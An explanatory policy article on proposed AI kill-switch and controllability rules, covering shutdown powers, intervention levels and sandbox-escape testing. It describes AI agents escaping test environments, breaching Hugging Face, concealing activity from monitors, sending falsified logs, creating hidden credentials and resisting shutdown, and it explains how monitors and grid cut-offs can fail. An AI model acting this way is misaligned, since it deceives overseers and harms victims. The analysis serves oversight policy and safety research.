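# International rules proposed for AI controllability and kill switches

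## What the proposed rules would require

Laws and proposed laws on AI controllability require that people remain able to direct, correct, interrupt and stop the most capable AI systems. Politicians and journalists usually speak of "kill switches", a phrase that covers two things a law has to treat separately. A shutdown capability is the technical and organisational ability to stop a system, and a shutdown power is the legal authority of a government or court to order a stop. Legislators, company executives, researchers and campaign groups have proposed versions of these rules, and some want one rule for the whole world, but no worldwide treaty in force contains such a rule.

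The proposed rules concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws usually identify them by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model) or by the developer's revenue. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who compares an AI kill switch to the single switch that stops every machine in a factory. Nitzberg says that for AI, such a switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

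### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their intended controls and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. An agent is a model running inside software that lets it take many steps, such as operating other programs, without a person approving each one.

People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed an intrusion lasting days, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself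 and for the world, in a statement quoted in Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

On July 23, two members of the US Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a kill-switch bill and cited the breach as a reason for it (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress at the frontier, and his co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches. On November 16, California sued OpenAI under its law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to stop its agents and misled the public. Its complaint also says that company officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure no court has examined (Smalley, *California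 sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

A kill switch may not have helped. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it could presumably have stopped them once somebody knew, but it failed to notice the problem in time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how OpenAI has since changed its procedure. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A rule that requires only an off switch would let the company decide whether to monitor its agents and when to pause them.

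### Where a frontier model runs

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run a copy. Most customers of the leading American companies never get the file. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that they send requests over the internet to a model on servers the company uses and receive answers, while the weights stay on those servers. A developer's switch is possible only because of this arrangement.

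The phrase "the developer's servers" is imprecise, though. Anthropic and OpenAI run mostly on computing power rented from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). At a site in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates their capacity as equivalent to roughly a million Nvidia H100 chips. The Decoder reported during the site's construction that a third company, Crusoe, had agreed to operate the facility and that Oracle had leased it for 15 years. So OpenAI controls the model, Oracle the machines and Crusoe the building. At Google, by contrast, one corporate group owns both the AI laboratory and most of the chips it uses.

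Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. An authority trying to stop an AI system at the hardware level would need to contact only a few firms, if the system was running on their machines.

### Shutdown, testing and outside checks

Under most proposals, developers would need some mix of shutdown capability, controllability testing and independent evaluation. A developer can meet one of these requirements while failing another, though people tend to treat them as the same.

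The most straightforward requirement is the ability to shut a model down. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Lieu and Moran's bill in the US House of Representatives, would have the Department of Homeland Security require large developers to be able to stop inference (the running of a model to produce answers or actions), cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider graduated controls that let a developer slow the model, disable one of its abilities or move dependent services to an earlier model before stopping it completely. An inspector could check most of these capabilities with a drill.

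A drill reveals little about how a model behaves when somebody tries to stop it in the middle of a task. A controllability test examines this by measuring whether a system accepts limits, correction and shutdown. A developer's shutdown switch might work in every drill while the agent, in use, hides what it is doing from the people who control the switch. The House bill addresses this risk by requiring companies to report incidents that include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction and a model's concealment of its capabilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism. But the requirement covers only events outside structured testing, and the bill does not require companies to look for such behaviour before release.

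A requirement for independent evaluation specifies who tests an AI system. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for four risks, including loss of control. Loss of control means that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system, with harmful results. Amodei's proposal would require both testing and an outside tester, but a law could instead let companies test their own models and publish the results.

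Tests of Anthropic's monitoring give some reason to want outside checks. The company ran 40 simulated attacks against its automated monitor, ten times each. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Anthropic, to its credit, published these figures itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has patched.

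### Being able to stop, and having to

One subsection of the House bill requires developers to maintain the means of stopping a model. Another authorises the Secretary of Homeland Security to order the use of those means after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The sponsors' summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026), also separates the two provisions. A legislature could pass either one without the other.

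If the rules require only that a company be able to shut down its AI, the company decides when to do so. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, doubts that companies would use even a switch that was trivial to build, because they would lose money and competitive position. "The incentives are just not aligned," he told Hall. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for both companies and governments to have switches, partly because a regulator might need to stop several companies at once.

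A less familiar problem arises when a government has the power to order a restriction but the company lacks the technical means to apply it selectively. This happened in the United States in June 2026, when the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. No statute on AI shutdown existed. Rozenshtein judges that the department most likely relied on export-control regulations, and the government had never before used such controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic could turn the models off within hours but could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone worldwide. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls.

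The episode is a fair argument for the graduated measures in the House bill. It is also relevant to how a law should grant the power. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and wants Congress to set standards and a process.

### The levels at which a stop can act

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes kill switches that can operate at many "intervention levels", from the hardware up to the software through which a model acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control of the switch, who need not be the model's developer. A stop at any level can be targeted or broad. The table applies this scheme to six levels and lists the usual operators, though arrangements vary.

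| Level | Who usually operates the stop | A narrow stop | A broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Chip owner, often a cloud company | Disconnect one chip | Halt every chip that lacks a valid authorisation |
| Facility | Data-centre operator | Cut power to one rack of servers | Cut power to the whole site |
| Network | Cloud company or internet provider | Block one internet address | Sever connections among many addresses |
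| Model access | Developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Suspend one account | Stop the model for all users |
| Credentials | Organisation that deploys the agent | Revoke one agent's passwords and keys | Revoke those of every agent in the organisation |
| Agent software | Organisation that deploys the agent | Halt one request or session | Block the software for all agents |

The most ambitious designs are for chips. Nitzberg suggests a keep-alive signal that the authorities would send to every data-centre chip each minute. A chip that missed the signal would stop operating. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar "operating license" without which a chip would not run. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank concedes that they would need hardening against determined attempts to circumvent them, and that countries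 with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the technology into every such chip. Nvidia already sells a more modest product, which Lacsina describes in *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* as able to quarantine an agent within milliseconds of its crossing a security boundary.

At the facility, the method is crude. "You literally unplug a cable," Vermeer says. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that no American official could lawfully cut the power quickly. Unplugging a site also stops everything else running there.

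Stops near the software end do much less damage, and companies can buy them now. Salesforce's MuleSoft division offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials that the agent needs for its task. MuleSoft says the order to halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the vendor's own claim, and an independent evaluator would want to check it.

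The right level depends on what has gone wrong. Feldgoise and colleagues observe that if a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an account or internet address may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped from a contained environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broad interventions at once, and coordination among the companies that control them. Whoever gives the order has to work out where the incident originates, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to confirm that it worked.

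A duty that falls on the developer alone therefore covers only some of the rows in the table. The House bill applies to companies that operate a covered model and offer it to others. Oracle, which owns the chips in Abilene, would probably have no duty under the bill for OpenAI's models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a research paper on what a halt to AI development would take, starts instead with data centres, giving criteria for deciding which ones need monitoring and controls such as chip kill-switches and limits on the connections between chips.

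### Copies outside the developer's reach

A developer's shutdown mechanisms work only on copies of a model that the developer can access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Once someone has done so, closing accounts or turning off servers affects only the copies the developer runs itself. A copy on a university's computers, for example, can run without contacting the developer, and the developer cannot recall the file.

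Someone still operates each copy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that large cloud companies offer open-weight models as a hosted service. Each company could stop the copies it hosts. Cutting a machine's power or network connection works whatever model it is running, but finding all the machines is difficult. Vermeer thinks that existing security tools could contain a system as long as defenders know where it is, but that a global stop would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

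How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. In October 2026 the best of them at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A rule that covers only hosted models would thus be useful at first because it would cover the most capable systems, but about half a year later models outside the rule would have comparable abilities. The bill before the US House of Representatives is roughly such a rule. It applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The department would consider how a developer releases its weights only as one factor when it updates the definitions. A company that published weights and hosted nothing would probably fall outside the bill.

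### Treaties, statutes, standards and promises

The documents called "the rules" differ widely in legal force, and much of the confusion about what they require comes from treating them as alike. A treaty binds the states that join it, but it usually creates no duty for a company until those states pass their own laws. Researchers who want an AI treaty often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention because international inspectors check compliance with both.

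A statute binds companies directly, within one jurisdiction. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). AGORA's summary lists no duty to maintain a shutdown capability. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in mid-September, so it had no legal force.

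A technical standard sets out how to do something, such as how quickly a stop must take effect or what evidence proves that it did. Companies may ignore a standard unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. The House bill would leave a gap because it would make shutdown capability compulsory but keep the standards for shutting a model down voluntary. The department would have to issue the rule requiring that capability within 90 days of enactment, and the standards would follow up to 90 days later.

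A voluntary commitment is weaker still. OpenAI's 30-minute procedure is its own policy, and no shutdown statute prevents the company from dropping it. Such promises can still have legal consequences. California is suing partly over what OpenAI told the public about its incidents, under a business-practices law that isn't specific to AI.

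## What happens when an authority orders an AI system shut down

In a white paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues ask what American officials could do about an AI agent that has escaped its operator's control. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed frontier model to run privately and fine-tunes it (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent at a colocation data centre, which rents space, power and network connections to many customers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the model's developer no control over the agent or the machines.

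Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. Then it starts extracting payments, which it calls consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the people defending against it. The firm sees nothing wrong because the agent is sending it falsified logs.

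The danger in this scenario is deliberately moderate. In a civilisational emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. If a few hundred organisations were compromised, they would probably feel bound by the law, so what the law allows matters. The private licence is the least typical detail, but a developer would be just as powerless if a firm had downloaded its open-weight model.

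### From monitoring to the power supply

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

The ladder starts with monitoring by the developer and by the firm that deployed the agent. Monitoring fails if the agent conceals its activity or nobody is watching carefully enough. In this case, the firm's monitoring has already failed because the logs are false. A victim, such as a hospital that queries an invoice, might well notice first.

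Next, the developer or a cloud provider can voluntarily disconnect the agent from networks and revoke its passwords and keys. This fails if the agent holds credentials that no human knows about. According to the paper, agents in testing have already acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators.

The developer can also try to shut down the model, but in this case that would achieve nothing because the copy runs on machines the developer doesn't control. An order to the developer under the AI Kill Switch Act would fail for the same reason, and the mid-sized firm would probably earn too little from the model for the bill to cover it.

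The authority can next turn to the data-centre operator, which can shut down the machines. This looks like the most promising step in the example, since the operator knows which machines the firm leases and may be able to switch off only those. But the operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. It might understandably hesitate if the customer was paying its bills and insisted that nothing was wrong. A court order could overcome a refusal, but it would take time.

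If the operator doesn't act, the authorities could try to force others to cut the building's network connections. They would need action from the transit providers that carry traffic between networks, the internet exchanges where networks meet, and the colocation operator. Every connection has to be cut, because the agent may need only one. Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers to force these cuts "ill-suited, untested, or both".

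In the last step, the utility, the grid operator or the government disconnects the building from the electricity grid. This fails if backup power keeps the building running, or if the agent has access to computers outside US jurisdiction.

These six chances to stop the agent are not independent. The paper gives four reasons why the authorities might resort to cutting the power: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the agent has compromised the systems meant to control it, or nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable agent could bring about all four. It could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry it out. This is a good reason to have at least one way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the firm's software or the firm's own account of what is happening. Cutting the power seems at first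 to meet that requirement.

### Why cutting the power may not work

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

The agent is hard to find because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it. Axios points out that a powerful system may also be running across many computers at once. In the Brown example, the firm's lease gives an address, which makes the search much easier until the agent rents elsewhere.

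A national register of large computing sites may soon exist for a different reason. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, is drafting rules that would require the owners and operators of such sites to register. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives a draft threshold of 50 megawatts, while Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* gives one of 20. Either version would give officials a contact for a large site, but it wouldn't show which customer's agent was running on which rack, and it would leave out small sites.

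Backup power is the best-documented way a shutdown can fail. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection. PJM, which operates the grid serving Virginia, counts three large transfers of data centres to backup power in the state since 2024.

The largest such disconnection of data centres happened on July 22, 2026. At 7:56 in the morning, a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line in northern Virginia out of service. The data centres' protective equipment reacted to the disturbance by switching them to backup power. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage on the grid, which caused more of them to switch. Within about two minutes, roughly 3,800 megawatts of demand had left the grid, nearly 4% of the load on PJM's system. The data centres' operators moved the load back within 30 minutes.

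In July 2024, a smaller group of data centres stayed off the grid for longer. About 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off after a lightning arrester failed, and most of it did not return for hours. According to a Power Magazine article by an engineer who designs power systems for Amazon's data centres, some sites typically switch to backup power after three voltage disturbances within a minute, then stay on it until somebody reconnects them by hand. During the switch, batteries take over almost instantly, a signal starts the generators, and, in the article's words, "the facility keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

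A utility that deliberately disconnected a site would presumably set off the same sequence. The Virginia events show that a site can last for hours, which may be long enough for an agent that is trying to move. They don't establish how much longer it could last, which would depend on its fuel and on whether it could get more. The federal government relies on data centres' ability to run on backup power. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reports that in July the department told East Coast data centres to switch to their generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning.

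Some future data centres won't have a grid connection that authorities could cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes two gas-powered, off-grid data centres under development in West Texas, one by Amazon with a planned capacity of 7.6 gigawatts and one by Microsoft and Chevron with about 2 gigawatts. To stop either one, authorities would have to interrupt its gas supply or get the operator to cooperate.

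The law is the remaining obstacle. Heatmap News' *Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) says American power grid rules were not written for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually obtain a court order, but the agent could have copied itself elsewhere by then. A judge would also want evidence, but the firm's logs would show a well-behaved agent. Colgan and colleagues still think the courts are the realistic route if private companies refuse to act, and they call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

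They also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The criticism is fair for the case in the paper, where the developer has nothing to switch off, but slightly unfair to the House bill, which would require developers to maintain the means of stopping their models. Who should decide is also far from settled. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would stop and when its use would be justified.

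### An agent that stays where it is

The paper covers only the domestic authority of the United States over facilities where American frontier models are in use. It leaves out controls built into the model and international coordination. It also assumes that the agent can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that this isn't true of all agents, and that a shutdown is unlikely to work against one that can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

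The example itself casts doubt on that assumption. The agent has a few hundred compromised organisations to choose from and can create credentials under a billing account that suppliers trust. Most hospitals probably don't have the hardware to run a frontier model, but the agent could use the billing account to rent it from a cloud company. It might still be unable to move if it couldn't access its own weights, or if copying such a large file set off an alarm. The example would be stronger if the paper explained what kept the agent from moving.

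A court order that takes three days can stop an agent that needs two weeks to arrange somewhere else to run, but not one that needs an afternoon. The value of a legal power to cut electricity therefore depends on how quickly agents can move, and on whether the security around model weights slows them down.

### The same agent on foreign hardware

Suppose the firm is still American but leases its machines in a second country. Colgan and colleagues don't analyse this case, but it is fairly easy to work out from their ladder. The table assumes the data-centre operator is a local company with no American parent.

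| Step | Who acts in the original example | Is a foreign government needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer and deploying firm | No, though inspecting the machines requires the foreign operator's help |
| Voluntary disconnection and revoked credentials | Developer and cloud provider | No, if foreign providers agree to help |
| Model shutdown | Developer | No, but the developer still has no control over this copy |
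| Facility shutdown | Data-centre operator | Yes, if the operator refuses |
| Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Yes, for networks in the host country |
| Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Yes, unless the foreign utility agrees to act by itself |

So the steps that depend on willing companies barely change, but American authorities lose control of most of the compulsory ones. A US court could still order the firm to end its lease and ask the foreign operator to switch the machines off. This might work well if the operator cooperates, but the agent has access to the firm's accounts and could send the operator contrary instructions in the firm's name. The government could also try to make American network companies block traffic from the foreign site. That might protect some victims in the United States,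 but the agent would still be running and could look for another route.

Who owns a data centre could matter more than where it is. A few American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and a court may be able to reach a foreign data centre through its American parent. A data centre owned by a local colocation company has no such parent for the court to act through.

The foreign government would have reasons to hesitate. In this example, the limited evidence is in the United States, and many of the victims may be too. The other customers in the building, who would lose service in a shutdown, are more likely to be local. The government would be accepting damage at home to protect people abroad, relying on American officials who could be wrong. Those officials would also have no accepted test to apply. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control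 Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

Some governments have begun to plan for such emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities now treat AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, comparable to natural disasters, cyberattacks and epidemics. China requires assessments before deployment and reports of incidents, but the paper describes the country's mechanisms for preparing for emergencies as underdeveloped. A plan for domestic incidents also wouldn't by itself establish how officials in Beijing should respond to an urgent request from Washington.

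### RAND on preparing for an emergency

The Brown paper by Colgan and colleagues takes its definition of loss of control from the RAND report by Somani and colleagues. The Brown paper is mostly about what happens after the easier measures have failed, while the RAND report focuses more on noticing a loss of control early and agreeing on what to do.

Somani and colleagues found that governments and companies lack a common framework for analysing these incidents and don't agree on the best warning signs. Detection relies on developers' own tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, and outsiders do little checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. The report recommends a shared definition with criteria for detection, tracking of computing resources, and safe channels for AI company employees to disclose problems. It also suggests that governments consider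 mandatory reporting of risks and incidents.

For the stage between detection and action, the report recommends that developers write clear escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. It also recommends that developers, governments and the public institutes that test AI for safety coordinate better across borders. These steps would help at the points where the Brown example goes wrong. A cloud company that had rehearsed with the firm's data-centre operator would know whom to call, and a government that had agreed on criteria beforehand could decide faster whether the agent met them. However, the report warns that containment may fail if an AI system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects it, and the agent in the Brown example has had several weeks in which it could have done so.

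RAND also ran an exercise four times in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president. This emergency is much larger than the one in the Brown paper, and the agents have already spread.

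In another RAND paper, Vermeer considers three options that might still work at that point: an electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and a specialised "tool AI" to hunt the rogue system. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable or effective solution. Shutting down the internet could make it harder for the rogue AI to spread and coordinate, but the network has so many redundant routes in so many countries that the shutdown probably wouldn't be complete. A tool AI would be more targeted, but it is speculative, and people could lose control of it too.

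Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on preventing a loss of control and have written very little about what to do afterwards. His framework combines containing and neutralising the AI system with preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand the damage. This preparation deserves more weight than it usually gets in discussions of kill switches. If the global options are as poor as Vermeer thinks, a hospital that can keep working without its networked systems is a more dependable protection than a plan to shut down the internet, and it would also be useful during a shutdown.

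### What else a shutdown would stop

The narrowest effective measure in the Brown example is to switch off the machines that the firm leases. The firm and its customers lose the service, but nobody else in the building has to be affected unless the agent has moved to other machines there.

If the operator can't isolate those machines, or doesn't trust its own records, it may have to shut down the whole site. Other tenants would then lose their systems even though they had done nothing wrong. A hospital that keeps its patient records there could run its lights on its own generators, but staff couldn't open the records unless the hospital had a copy elsewhere. A utility that runs its outage-management software there might still be able to supply electricity but would find it harder to locate and repair faults. The agent could also have broken into both organisations, in which case the shutdown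 would harm some of the people it was meant to protect.

Cutting the whole building's network connections would have much the same effect on tenants who use their systems remotely. The machines would keep running, which preserves evidence and makes it easier to restore service. But the agent would also keep running, and if a connection were missed, it could still act while the hospital and the utility were cut off. Blocking only the agent's known addresses would spare the other tenants, but an agent with unknown accounts may have other ways out.

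Cutting the grid connection does almost nothing at first, because the generators start and every tenant keeps working, including the agent. When the fuel runs out, they all lose power at once. To make the measure work quickly, somebody would also have to stop the generators, which means getting into the building or persuading its operator. Anyone who could do that could probably switch off only the machines running the agent. This seems a stronger objection to an electrical kill switch than the legal one, since a legislature could change the law fairly easily.

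Disconnecting many sites at once would endanger the grid too. When large loads disconnect suddenly, generators produce more power than is being used, and frequency and voltage rise. PJM says such spikes can damage equipment or cause further disturbances. Its operators controlled the July 2026 event without significant effects on reliability, so the grid can absorb a sudden loss of that size, at least under favorable conditions. Disconnecting sites in planned stages would be safer but would give the agent more time to act.

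A regional shutdown could affect people far from the region. In slides presented alongside Wharton's, the utility Dominion claims that two clusters of data centres in northern Virginia process 70% of the world's internet traffic. The slides give no basis for that figure, so it is probably best treated as a rough indication that a great deal depends on the area. Even if the share were much lower, cutting off both clusters would be a drastic response to the agent in the Brown example. Shutting down the global internet would be worse still, and Vermeer expects it to severely disrupt essential functions of society.

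When a developer stops a widely used model everywhere, as it can with copies on servers it controls, the buildings and networks keep working, but every organisation that relies on the model loses it at the same moment. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that this could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organisations to have a plan. The blog post *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* suggests that regulators require AI providers to be able to switch customers to an older model that is weaker but safer while the dangerous one is off. A hospital using AI to summarise notes might then get worse summaries for a few days instead of none. The provider would have to pay to keep the older model ready to run and to test that customers' software still worked with it. It would also need good reason to think that the older model didn't have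 the same fault as the new one.

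## Testing whether a model stays under human control

A fallback model is a safe substitute only if there is good evidence about how it behaves. A regulator could require such evidence by having every frontier model pass a controllability test before release. Such a test is fairly easy to write, but a pass is harder to interpret, mostly because recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

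### Why an agent might resist a stop

Cutting the power fails if nobody can reach the machine or a generator takes over. The system itself can also prevent a shutdown. An agent rewarded for finishing a task can't finish it once it is off, and avoiding shutdown helps it with almost any goal unless something in its design offsets this. In experiments, some language models have interfered with shutdown when it would have kept them from completing a task.

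*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyzes when an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person, who either allows it or switches the agent off. In the simplest version, the person knows whether the action is good, but the agent is unsure.

Suppose the agent is considering a payment. It estimates a 70% chance that the payment is worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 7, because the person will allow a good payment and block a bad one. So the agent gains 3 by leaving the switch working. The gain comes entirely from its uncertainty. If it were sure the payment was good, acting and waiting would both be worth 10.

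But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly in a fraction *e* of cases, waiting is worth 7 − 10*e*, which is less than the 4 from acting at once when *e* is above 30%. An agent that is 99% sure gets 9.8 from acting at once and 9.9 − 10*e* from waiting, so it does better by not waiting if the person is wrong more than 1% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the agent has a reason to defer only if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. This is awkward for regulators because more capable models will often have good reason to be confident, and a model can also be confident and wrong.

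In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, even though its goals would normally give it a reason to resist. They wanted this cooperation not to depend on the agent's doubts. A corrigible agent wouldn't deceive or manipulate its operators. It would repair a broken shutdown mechanism, or at least report the fault, and make sure that people could also stop any new agent it built.

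Developers could reward an agent for shutting down on request, but the right reward is hard to choose. If finishing the task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 5, the agent has an incentive to keep the button from being pressed. If shutting down is worth 15, it has an incentive to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving. If both are worth 10, it has no incentive to tamper with the button, but also none to repair a broken one or build one into another agent. Soares and colleagues studied more careful ways to make an agent indifferent to shutdown and found none that met all their requirements.

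Unlike the agents in these papers, language models don't have a single explicit payoff, so neither paper predicts what a particular model will do. But they suggest that a test should cover more than the stop command. The agent in the Brown University example sent its operator false logs and created credentials nobody knew about. A test for deception might have caught it well before anyone needed a kill switch.

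### What ISO/IEC TS 8200 means by controllability

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC as TS 8200, defines controllability as the property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". The system must be able to represent its state to the controller well enough to be controlled, and it must be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions. The controller can be an authorised person or another external agent, which seems to include an automated monitor.

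The condition about representing the system's state is easy to overlook in a debate about kill switches, but OpenAI did not meet it during the Hugging Face breach. The specification also treats uncertain states as unsafe, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts now follows a similar principle.

The other condition fits frontier models less well. TS 8200 defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which a system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions", for reasons such as a communication failure or a lack of resources. This describes a robot that has lost its radio link, but not an agent that receives a stop instruction and could follow it but works around it. A regulator borrowing the definition would probably want to replace "cannot" with "does not".

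TS 8200 also recommends that qualified people be able to observe each state of a system, for example through logs, and that each state last long enough for them to test it. Both recommendations are realistic for a machine with a few operating modes. But a language-model agent has no separate mode for getting around a restriction, and its logs may look much the same whether it is doing so or doing its assigned work.

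The specification has clauses on verification and validation, including functional tests of controllability. However, it is voluntary and is meant mainly to guide design and use.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic's newest models give an idea of what a controllability test can measure. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply to use Mythos.

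Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, did so in 3.3%, and the earlier Mythos 5 did so in 39%.

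*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) probably describes the same test. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox that has a weakness, and places something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did.

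If the 3.1% does come from Siren, a regulator who counted every time the model reached outside would record roughly six to eleven times as many failures as one who counted only the times it used what it found there. There is a case for the narrower count, because an agent may come across a gap innocently while doing its work, and punishing it for looking could make it less useful. But if an agent can attack other systems, the people containing it would want to know about every exit.

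The software around a model also affects its score. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96%. A law would have to specify whether the model must pass by itself or only as part of a product. Testing the product seems reasonable for a hosted model, because the developer controls both the model and the software around it. An open-weight model should probably have to pass alone, since anyone who downloads it can run it without the protections.

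The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large enough to matter, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small for a regulator to use in ranking those two models. Anthropic would have needed roughly 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish a difference of 0.2 percentage points from chance.

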